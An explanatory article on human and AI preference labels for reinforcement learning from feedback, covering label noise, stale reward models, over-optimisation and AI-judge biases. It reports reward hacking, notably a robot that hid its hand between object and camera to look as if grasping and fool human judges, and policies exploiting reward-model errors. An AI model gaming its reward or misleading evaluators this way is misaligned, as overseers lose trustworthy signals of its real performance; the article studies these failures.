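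The researchers used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro driver to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. They gave all the labels themselves and judged the results by eye. The experiments show that a person can convey a goal through comparisons alone, but are weaker evidence that someone unfamiliar with the system could do it as easily.

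### Live verdicts, stored labels

In this method, the reward always came from a model fitted to a database of human verdicts, even for clips that people had compared directly. People gave the verdicts during training, but the verdicts were stored, and the reward model reused them later.

Even in the original example of live comparison, some labels became quite old during training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons, 175 out of 700, showed the behaviour of a policy that had not yet learned anything. New labels also arrived more slowly as training went on, at half the initial rate after two million frames. For Atari, the program kept only the latest 3,000 labels and cycled through them continuously, so that new labels would carry enough weight. By the end of a 5,500-label run, it had discarded the first 2,500.

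Christiano's team also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had learned from early play and captured only part of what makes play good, and the policy maximised that part. The team concluded that human feedback needs to be "intertwined" with training.

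The labels in this test came from a script, although Leike and colleagues describe the Pong failure as a result of stopping human feedback early. When the script kept labelling new behaviour throughout training, the policy learned Pong about as well as it did from the true score. The experiment is good evidence that labelling must continue as the policy's behaviour changes, but it provides no evidence that a person must do it.

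### What a live verdict measures

Live labelling ensures that a person has looked at the policy's current behaviour, but their opinion of it may not be settled. One way to check is to ask them again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they were well placed to know what they wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

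If all the pairs were equally hard and nobody declared a tie, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single verdict is a noisy measurement even of that person's own preference.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone else reverses their verdict. Psychologists call the failure to notice *choice blindness*. In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between photographs of faces. When the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

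Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public preference dataset released by Anthropic. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant a single answer on a new page, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked for a written reason. On four of these pages, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. For example, one participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

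Some participants were not completely fooled. Wu used language models to work out which answer each written reason described. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reason fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, so the participant apparently remembered something of the choice despite not objecting. In 21% it fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). Wu counts 40% of participants as showing some awareness of the swaps, including those who mentioned them only in a final questionnaire.

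The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary labelling project would already have recorded the participant's actual choice. Participants also could no longer see the two answers side by side, and they were asked for a written reason, which most projects never request.

The experiment undermines the idea that people can reliably confirm their labels afterwards. If a faulty program recorded the wrong button, asking labellers to explain the recorded choices would probably uncover few of the errors. Labellers would also give plausible reasons for choices they hadn't made. A live label still passes the changed-judgement test, but a gold standard should also give roughly the same result when repeated, and people often judge close pairs differently the second time.

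*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some judgments express no preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these to the absence of any real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. For instance, the same person can find a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

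The team selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't describe labels in general. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

### When noise averages out

The usual defence of human labels is that their inconsistencies average out. For random slips, this is correct. Suppose that slips reverse a fraction ε of the labels. If people really prefer the polite answer with probability p, it will win in the data with probability

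p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

With p = 0.73 and ε = 0.2, the probability that a labeller picks the polite answer is about 0.64. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.57, but the polite answer still gets the higher reward, as it would for any ε below one half. Christiano's team allowed for mistakes by assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, so their reward model never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence.

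Wu's experiments with reward models show the same pattern. When Wu reversed a random 30% of the labels in the Anthropic dataset, the smaller of two reward models lost only 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. But the average gap between its scores for winning and losing answers halved when only about 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, changes little as this gap shrinks.

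Averaging works much less well when the errors are concentrated on close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, the models learned almost nothing. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that people also waver most on close pairs. But Wu's test is harsher than ordinary wavering, because Wu reversed all of the close pairs, and a labeller who guessed at random would get about half of them right.

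Errors that lean in one direction don't average out when more labels are collected from the same mix of people. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

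This doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right. The link may exist partly because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The team also leaves open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

Errors that all labellers share are the most dangerous to training, because the policy can learn to exploit them. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. This fooled the people who were judging the current policy's behaviour during training. It would probably have fooled anyone else watching through that camera, so more labels would only have reinforced the behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped labellers judge depth.

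## Stored judgements and how they age

Developers store and reuse most preference labels because asking people again costs money and takes time. As the policy changes, these labels can become less useful even if they still record people's preferences accurately. Researchers usually discuss this problem as a choice between "online" and "offline" training, but they use "online" in at least three ways.

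### Three meanings of "online"

"Online" most often describes how the behaviour is sampled. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls training online when it uses samples from the current policy, and offline when it uses fixed samples from the reference model. By this definition, the standard method with a reward model is online even if the newest human labels are a year old.

"Online" can also mean that the judgements are new and about the policy's current behaviour, or that a person gives them in real time while the system is running.

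These properties often occur separately. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to follow people's instructions in a simulated 3D playhouse. Raters watched recordings of the agent and marked moments of progress or error, and the reward model treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same recording. The raters' judgements were new but not made in real time. Some of Meta's annotators did judge in real time, comparing two answers at every turn of a chat with a character, but the alternative answers could come from any model in a fixed pool, so the annotators could be judging behaviour that was not the current policy's.

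| Training method | Fresh behaviour | Fresh verdicts | Person answering in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | no | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model | yes | predicted only | no |
| Online DPO, with a reward model choosing the winners | yes | predicted only | no |
| New human labels between rounds of training | at the start of each round | yes | not necessarily |
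| Human comparisons while training runs, as in 2017 | yes | yes, on a small sample | yes |

A reward model scores answers the policy has just written, but each score is a prediction based on stored labels. DPO on a fixed dataset uses neither new answers nor new judgements. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes its use of fixed data to the cost and delay of gathering human feedback.

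Online DPO adds fresh behaviour by having the current policy write two answers. The better one is selected, and the policy is trained on the pair with the usual DPO loss. In the on-policy experiments of *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), a ranking model called PairRM chose the better answer. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) points out that a reward model can still mislabel such pairs when it has to extrapolate, so online DPO inherits the reward model's bias.

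Freshness also comes in degrees. Many "online" methods collect answers in batches and update the policy several times on each batch. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* calls this "only partially online".

### From old verdicts to wrong rewards

Suppose people have compared many pairs of answers to the student with the late assignment, and usually preferred the polite ones. The reward model learns to associate apologies with preferred answers. Training on its scores then makes the policy more polite, until almost every answer contains an apology.

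At this point the labels become less useful. Most compare polite answers with curt ones, which the policy no longer writes. The reward model now has to rank polite answers against each other, and few labels show which of two polite answers is better. It still scores every answer, but it is extrapolating from a pattern in which more apology meant a better answer. It may therefore give the highest score to an answer with five apologies. If the policy ever produces one, training will make such answers more likely.

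The same sequence occurs in general as the policy changes. Its outputs leave the region that people judged, the reward model extrapolates, and optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the middle steps as a mismatch caused by training itself, because optimising the policy moves its answers away from those the reward model learned from. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Abramson and colleagues call human judgements of a policy "local" for this reason. A reward model built from them is useful only "in the neighbourhood of the current policy", so people must keep labelling as training proceeds.

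Optimisation makes extrapolation much more dangerous. Suppose the real quality of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On familiar kinds of answer, the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 100 answers from the policy will then score about 2.8 on average and have a real quality of about 2.2. On unfamiliar answers, the error might have a standard deviation of 2. The top answer would then score about 5.6, but its real quality would be only about 1.1, half as high as before.

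In general, if the error has standard deviation e, the real share of the top answer's score is

1 / (1 + e²),

which is 80% for e = 0.5 and 20% for e = 2. With independent errors, the selected answer is still better than average. Systematic errors, such as extra credit for every apology, can make it worse than average.

In this failure, which researchers call *over-optimisation*, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits the damage but also limits how much the policy can improve.

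DPO also depends on what its dataset covers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove in an idealised setting that DPO does not raise the probability of an excellent answer that never appears in its comparisons. The result holds less strictly in a real network, where training on one answer also affects similar ones, but the loss still does not directly favour the missing answer.

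DPO's loss also does not measure drift towards answers outside the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that such offline methods are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data covers the whole range of answers, whereas online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. The paper proposes a hybrid that learns preferences from the stored pairs and uses new, unlabelled answers from the policy to measure how far the policy has drifted. The hybrid outperformed plain DPO in the paper's experiments.

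### What fresh behaviour can fix

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline methods in an early controlled experiment. Both methods started with the same stored comparisons and used the same loss. The offline method trained the policy directly on these comparisons. The online method first trained a preference model on them, then used that model to label pairs of responses generated by the current policy. A separate "golden" preference model stood in for people and was used to evaluate the results.

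The online method reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at any given distance from the starting policy. This was surprising because the preference model had learned from the same comparisons, so the online method had no extra information about what people want.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Neither wider coverage nor better answers in the dataset convincingly explained it, and larger policies did not close it. The offline policies were better at identifying which of two stored answers had won, but worse at writing answers. Building the offline dataset from answers close to what the starting policy would write did help. A plausible reading is that labels are most useful when they concern mistakes the policy actually makes.

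However, both methods eventually over-optimised. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. Using fresh behaviour gave better results from the same judgements but did not stop the policy from exploiting errors in them.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how recent the behaviour has to be. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A copy of the policy wrote the answers, and they varied how many training updates passed before the copy received the policy's latest weights. For chat prompts, one fixed reward model scored all the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair.

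The untrained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as judge. Training only on answers from the original model raised this to 53.2%. Refreshing the copy every ten updates raised it to 81.6%, and refreshing it after every update raised it to 83.1%. Slightly stale answers therefore worked almost as well as fresh ones. But refreshing the copy only every hundred updates made chat training too unstable.

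The team's mathematics experiment separates old behaviour from old verdicts more cleanly. A program checked each solution against a known answer, so the verdicts could not become outdated. Offline training still did worse, scoring 53.7% on a standard test against 58.7% for fully online training. Refreshing every hundred updates gave 58.9%, effectively the same as the online result. The offline method's disadvantage must therefore come from its old solutions.

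The chat results also show signs of over-optimisation. Answers grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the team had to correct for this when choosing which version to keep. The chat-trained model's score on the mathematics test fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The chat prompts seldom required mathematics, and the reward model's scores did not preserve that ability.

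Results in other languages are more mixed. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model trained on English preferences to rank a model's answers in seven European languages. Training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own answers improved its results in 10 of 14 tests. Training it on answers from aya-3B produced smaller gains, of at most 1.7 points, and some small losses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters more than their quality. But aya-3B is a smaller model, so this comparison does not fully separate source from quality.

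They also tried online DPO on Danish tasks. The offline version gained about 0.6 points and kept them, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. They suggest that continuous training against the reward model amplified its biases. The test covered one language, and the online version used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, so they call the result suggestive. It fits the theory, because fresh behaviour exposes the policy to more of the reward model's judgements, including its mistaken ones.

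### What fresh verdicts add

If the reward model's errors are the problem, the obvious remedy is to collect new judgements of the current policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts. A large reward model, standing in for human labellers, compared the answers, and a much smaller reward model learned from the comparisons. The policy then trained on the smaller model's scores, while the larger model measured the policy's actual performance.

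In the first round, the policy's real score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than training it only on labels from the latest round. The older labels clearly did no harm, but part of the advantage came from having more data, since a mixture of old and new labels no larger than a single round did only slightly better than the latest round alone.

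When Wolf's team updated the reward model with new judgements and used it to continue training an over-optimised policy, the policy often failed to recover. Starting again from the original policy in each round was more reliable.

Abramson's team ran two rounds with real people on a tower-building task. They collected about 55,000 recorded sessions with the first agent, trained a better agent on the resulting feedback, and then collected another 66,000 sessions with the new agent. The second round improved the agent further, and it scored higher than human players on the team's test. However, the second round also more than doubled the amount of data, so the experiment shows that repeated labelling works, but not how much of the gain came from labelling the newer agent.

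### How Meta's reward models aged

The best public record of how human labels age comes from Meta's work on its AI characters. Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models between September and December 2024, adding a new batch of annotators' comparisons each time, and tested every model on every batch. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model predicted correctly, first for existing conversations that annotators read and then, in brackets, for conversations they held themselves.

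| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 (60.8) | 57.2 (50.3) | 55.8 (50.0) | 57.5 (51.3) |
| October | 71.5 (63.4) | 72.1 (64.4) | 55.7 (51.0) | 55.5 (52.1) |
| November | 73.2 (64.5) | 74.3 (62.4) | 72.5 (62.8) | 61.9 (54.6) |
| December | 74.2 (64.4) | 73.5 (63.1) | 75.4 (64.8) | 74.2 (66.9) |

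On existing conversations, the September model was 22.5 points better than guessing, which would be right half the time, on its own batch but only 7.2 points better on October's. It lost about two-thirds of its advantage in less than a month. On conversations that annotators held themselves, it lost almost all of its advantage.

The September model's accuracy fell suddenly, and it was no lower in December than in October. If age alone made labels less useful, accuracy should have kept falling. It seems more likely that the batches differed from one another and that a model did well only on those it had learned from. Comparisons within a batch may also be very similar, in which case a model's score on its own batch would overstate its accuracy.

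At least three things could have changed between batches:

- *The answers.* Meta kept releasing new versions of the characters, and annotators also compared answers from other models and from rewriting prompts.
- *The prompts.* Users' conversations changed, partly because the characters gained new abilities such as generating images.
- *The standards.* Annotators might have begun to judge similar answers differently.

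The table cannot separate these causes, but it contains some evidence about standards. The December model predicted all four batches about equally well, which would be difficult if annotators had reversed their preferences. Nie's team attributes this consistency to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise from an answer's style which period it came from and apply that period's standard. The guidelines also changed at least once, when the team adjusted them to discourage excessive emojis.

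Developers could test each cause separately. Annotators could judge the September pairs again, which would reveal a change in standards. They could also judge pairs of new answers to September's prompts, or pairs of answers from September's model to new prompts. If only the answers or prompts have changed, the old labels are still valid and developers can add new ones, but if the standards have changed, some old labels are wrong by the new standard and need replacing.

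Nie and colleagues tested the effect of newer prompts during reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on recent conversations with the latest version and another copy on conversations with earlier versions. In a live trial, the copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, and 1.6% higher on breadth, which measures how regularly users engage.

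Both copies wrote new answers during training, so the difference came from the conversations that preceded those answers. Old conversations contain an old model's replies, which a policy tends to imitate. In another experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the policy's average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team traced this increase to the style of earlier turns. Old prompts can therefore give a policy a habit that the reward model does not reward.

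The twelfth version of the characters was optimised too far. Engagement depth fell and breadth was flat (+0.05%), even though this version won 70.7% of comparisons under the reward model for user traffic. Successful versions had usually won between 50% and 65% under that model. The twelfth version won only 43.7% under a second reward model, which was based on conversations from internal testing.

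The team concluded that the policy was producing answers that the reward model scored unreliably. It then capped reward-model win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat disagreement between the two reward models as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The exact limit is based largely on one failure, but the principle is sound. When a reward model's scores show an unusually large improvement, error in the reward model is one of the likelier explanations.

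### Ageing when the right answer is fixed

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of changing standards by using questions with known answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, they trained language models as judges to compare two solutions to a difficult mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect. Some judges learned from solutions by weaker, mostly older models, and others from solutions by stronger, mostly newer ones. The team used three base models and three training methods to produce nine judges of each kind.

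All nine judges trained on weaker models' solutions were less accurate on stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger solutions instead improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These newer judges could usually still assess the older solutions, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the older judges.

Old judges could also be updated rather than retrained from scratch. With DPO, judges trained from scratch on stronger solutions beat the old judges by 4.3 to 7.0 points. After the old judges were trained further on stronger solutions, this lead shrank to between 0 and 3.3 points.

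New problems reduced the judges' accuracy at least as much as new solutions did. In 17 of 18 cases, a judge was less accurate on new solutions to unfamiliar problems than on new solutions to familiar ones, by as much as 10.2 points.

These drops are mostly smaller than the 15 points that Meta's September model lost on existing conversations. Changes in the answers alone may therefore explain only part of Meta's result, but the tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other, because engagement depends on the reader and the correctness of a proof does not. Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of stronger models more than the effect of time, since their "old" group includes a model from October 2024 and their "new" group includes two from September 2024.

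### When old labels are safe to reuse

Reusing stored judgements is safest when the policy still produces answers like those that people compared. Lanchantin's results suggest that a few updates to the policy make little difference. A judgement's age in months is not a similar guide, because a policy can change a great deal in one day of training or stay the same for a year.

Older labels can also remain useful if the winning answers are better than anything the policy would normally write. Pan and colleagues paired the same poor answers with winners of increasing quality, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 25.8% with the weakest winners to 36.5% with the best. Changing the quality of the losing answers had much less effect. In a related experiment, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the existing winners were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7%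 when they were poor. A reward model graded the quality of the answers in these experiments.

An old dataset of excellent answers may therefore still help train a weaker policy, even though the policy would never have generated them. The dataset becomes less useful as the policy improves, because few of its answers are then better than the policy's own.

Stored labels also work for small corrections. Nie's team used DPO on a small set of stored preferences, some from the earlier Llama 3.1 project, to fix urgent safety and style problems. It used online training for its main goal, improving engagement. A short correction gives the policy less opportunity to start producing responses unlike the labelled ones than long training to maximize a score does.

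For longer training, the evidence favours keeping old labels and regularly adding new ones. Wolf's simulations and Meta's batches both suggest that old comparisons do little harm alongside newer ones, provided that the standards haven't changed. Developers can also give more weight to the most relevant old labels, but this doesn't provide judgements on kinds of answer that nobody has compared.

Stored judgements are riskiest when developers optimise hard against a reward model that nobody has updated, as in the 2017 Pong experiment. Developers can first ask people to compare a small sample of the current policy's answers, then check how often the reward model predicts their choices. Testing it on held-back labels from the old dataset is not enough. In October 2024, Meta's September model would still have looked accurate on September's comparisons, but it was right 50.3% of the time on the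 newest interactive chats.

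## Labels made by scripts, AI judges and written principles

Developers can get new labels on the current policy's behaviour without asking people, by using a short program, a recording of an expert or a language model to pick the winner of any pair. All such derived labels fail the changed-judgement test, because no person judged the pair. Human judgement still affects them indirectly, since someone wrote the program, played the game in the recording or drafted the language model's instructions.

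### Scripted labels

Scripts like those in the 2017 experiments pick the clip that earned more of a known reward, such as points in a video game, and record a tie if the totals are equal. The only human judgement is the decision about what earns reward, which the script then applies to every pair without error.

Using a script to label comparisons from a known reward is slightly circular, because preference learning is meant for tasks whose reward nobody can write down. It is still useful to researchers, who can hide the reward from the policy, answer its comparisons by script, and measure how much of the hidden reward the policy has recovered. Scripts also let them repeat an experiment many times, which is why Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used one for most of their runs in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

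In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether scripted labels are a good substitute for human ones. They taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using scripted labels for some policies and a crowd's labels for others. Each policy received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, the last after 190,000 of 500,000 training steps. For the crowd's labels, fifty people judged each pair, and the majority verdict became the label.

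In the first round, the robot had not yet learned anything about the tasks, so the crowd and the script could label the same pairs. Their labels matched on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. The crowd's labels nevertheless produced better policies. Relative to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, the crowd's policies scored 0.87 for walking, 0.66 for standing and 1.01 for running, while the script's scored 0.69, 0.54 and 0.96.

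Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties. At this stage, the robot's movements are mostly random, and people often had no preference between two clips. The script never labeled a pair as a tie, because two clips almost never earn exactly the same reward, so it trained the reward model to prefer some random movements over others. The crowd's ties presumably also explain some of the mismatched labels.

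The two kinds of policy then performed almost equally well until the final round of labels, after which the script's policies pulled ahead:

| Task | Crowd labels, after the final round | Scripted labels, after the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The team suggests that people struggle to guide a policy once both clips resemble the target behaviour. Agreement within the crowd had risen by then, so disagreement does not explain the result. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

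The comparison favours the script, because the researchers graded every policy with the same reward function that produced the scripted labels. If the crowd had a slightly different idea of what counts as standing well, its policy would score lower even if its labels conveyed that idea perfectly. But one of the crowd's policies fell short by any standard, because it was meant to walk and instead ran, with both feet off the ground at once.

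Scripts are reasonable for developing and comparing training methods, but results obtained with them may overestimate how well a method will work late in training when people provide the labels.

### Labels from an expert's play

Ibarz's team also made labels from recordings of an expert playing nine Atari games. They first trained the policy to imitate the expert. They then paired each clip of the policy's early play with a random clip from the recordings and automatically labelled the expert's clip as the winner. An initial batch of 500 ordinary comparisons, with two clips each, yielded 1,000 extra labels.

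The expert played the games but did not compare clips. Instead, a rule always labelled the expert's clips as better than the policy's. This helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. It did harm in Breakout, because the expert had not used the strong strategy of tunnelling the ball behind the wall. A person comparing the clips could have noticed when the policy outplayed the expert.

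In further runs, contractors made the comparisons instead of the script. Their labels worked better than scripted ones only in Beamrider. In most games the results were similar, and in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong the human labels were clearly worse. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy kept repeating fruitless movements that the reward model scored highly. In Enduro in 2017, however, human labels had worked better than the true score because they rewarded visible progress.

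Some of the shortfall reflects a difference in aims. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised dying, but the game's score does not. Their labels were wrong when measured against the score, but a developer who wanted an agent that played carefully might prefer them.

Like the 2017 Pong test, the same experiments suggest that labelling must continue during training but that a script can do it. Policies persistently exploited errors in the reward only when the team froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy on it.

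### How an AI judge labels a pair

No script can score advice to a student about a late assignment, so chatbot developers often ask another language model to judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe a typical procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". The judge's prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the question and two answers to compare. It ends with "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next word is "1" or "2".

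The program can read off the probability of each continuation without having the judge write anything. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.54 to "1" and 0.36 to "2", with the rest spread over other words. The program rescales these two probabilities to add up to one, which gives 0.6 and 0.4.

Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so the program asks again with the order reversed and averages the results. If the polite answer gets 0.8 in first place and 0.6 in second, its label is 0.7. The reward model then trains on the loss

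loss = −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d),

where d is the polite answer's score minus the curt one's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives a gap of about 0.85. A plain verdict that the polite answer wins would keep pushing the gap wider. The AI label therefore carries information about strength that a single human choice lacks. But 0.7 measures the judge's confidence, and it does not follow that 70% of people would choose the polite answer.

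In one common variation, the judge writes out its reasons before deciding, which usually brought its verdicts closer to people's in Lee's tests. In another, the program skips comparisons and asks the judge to rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The program multiplies each possible rating by the probability the judge assigns it and uses the sum as the reward. This removes the need for a separate reward model, which can go out of date as training proceeds, but the judge has to run throughout training.

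### AI labels against human labels in 2023

Earlier work had used AI labels without testing them directly against human ones. Using existing datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers, Lee's team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on AI labels for the same data. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, supplied the AI labels, and the policies were much smaller models from the same family. People then evaluated the trained policies.

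| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and the two policies performed about equally well when compared directly. AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness. Training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone.

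The AI judge agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, slightly above the 73–77% agreement between people. This comparison favours the judge, because the team tested it only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident. With the best prompts, the judge agreed with people on 69% of pairs for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

A much smaller judge, the same size as the policy, agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs. People still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, and the difference from the 71% for the large judge's policy was not significant. As with Metcalf's crowd and script, labels that differ on many pairs can lead to similar policies.

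Lee and colleagues warned that labels from an AI judge could pass its biases on to the policy. They recommended treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

### How well judges agree with people now

According to Lambert, developers now use AI judges to evaluate finished models and score answers against written rubrics, as well as to label preferences. The judges have become more capable, but their agreement with people has not risen as much as one might expect.

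*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from four developers on 400 comparisons with human labels. The highest agreement with the human labels was 71.0%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model. It had to score each answer on five criteria, explain its reasoning and judge the pair in both orders. Because ties were allowed, chance agreement was about 36% rather than 50%.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, report accuracies of about 84% for the strongest of 18 judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. But most of their test sets excluded pairs on which another strong model disagreed with the human label. On an unfiltered set of 500 pairs, the four best judges scored between 71.6% and 74.0%.

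These figures are close to the 73% rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another, although the tasks differ. A judge could do better than 73%. If all pairs were equally hard, a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match a single person's verdict about 84% of the time.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the newest judges may do better.

### Length, style and position

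Judges can also err consistently in one direction. Zhou's team measured this by taking pairs that people had compared and adding something irrelevant that might sway a judge towards the worse answer. To test for length bias, for example, they had a language model pad out the worse answer. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Position | Average over 12 biases |
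|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% |

Some of these reversals are ordinary inconsistency on close pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2% of all its verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of over 21%. The 10.2% figure therefore greatly overstates the bias of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the stronger judge.

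Reward models, which are often trained on human labels, have similar weaknesses. Two of those tested were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%. But the added distractions reversed 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's, a difference developers would miss if they checked only accuracy.

The tests for gender and race bias are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer, and several reward models then gave that answer a lower score. The lower scores may reflect prejudice, but the added sentence is also irrelevant and odd in a chatbot's answer, so a fair judge might lower the score too.

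Soumik tested AI judges for style bias by having them compare answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown might simply be easier to read, so two people judged 30 of the pairs as a small check. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of cases.

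Llama and both Gemini models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five usually recognised that the longer one was better.

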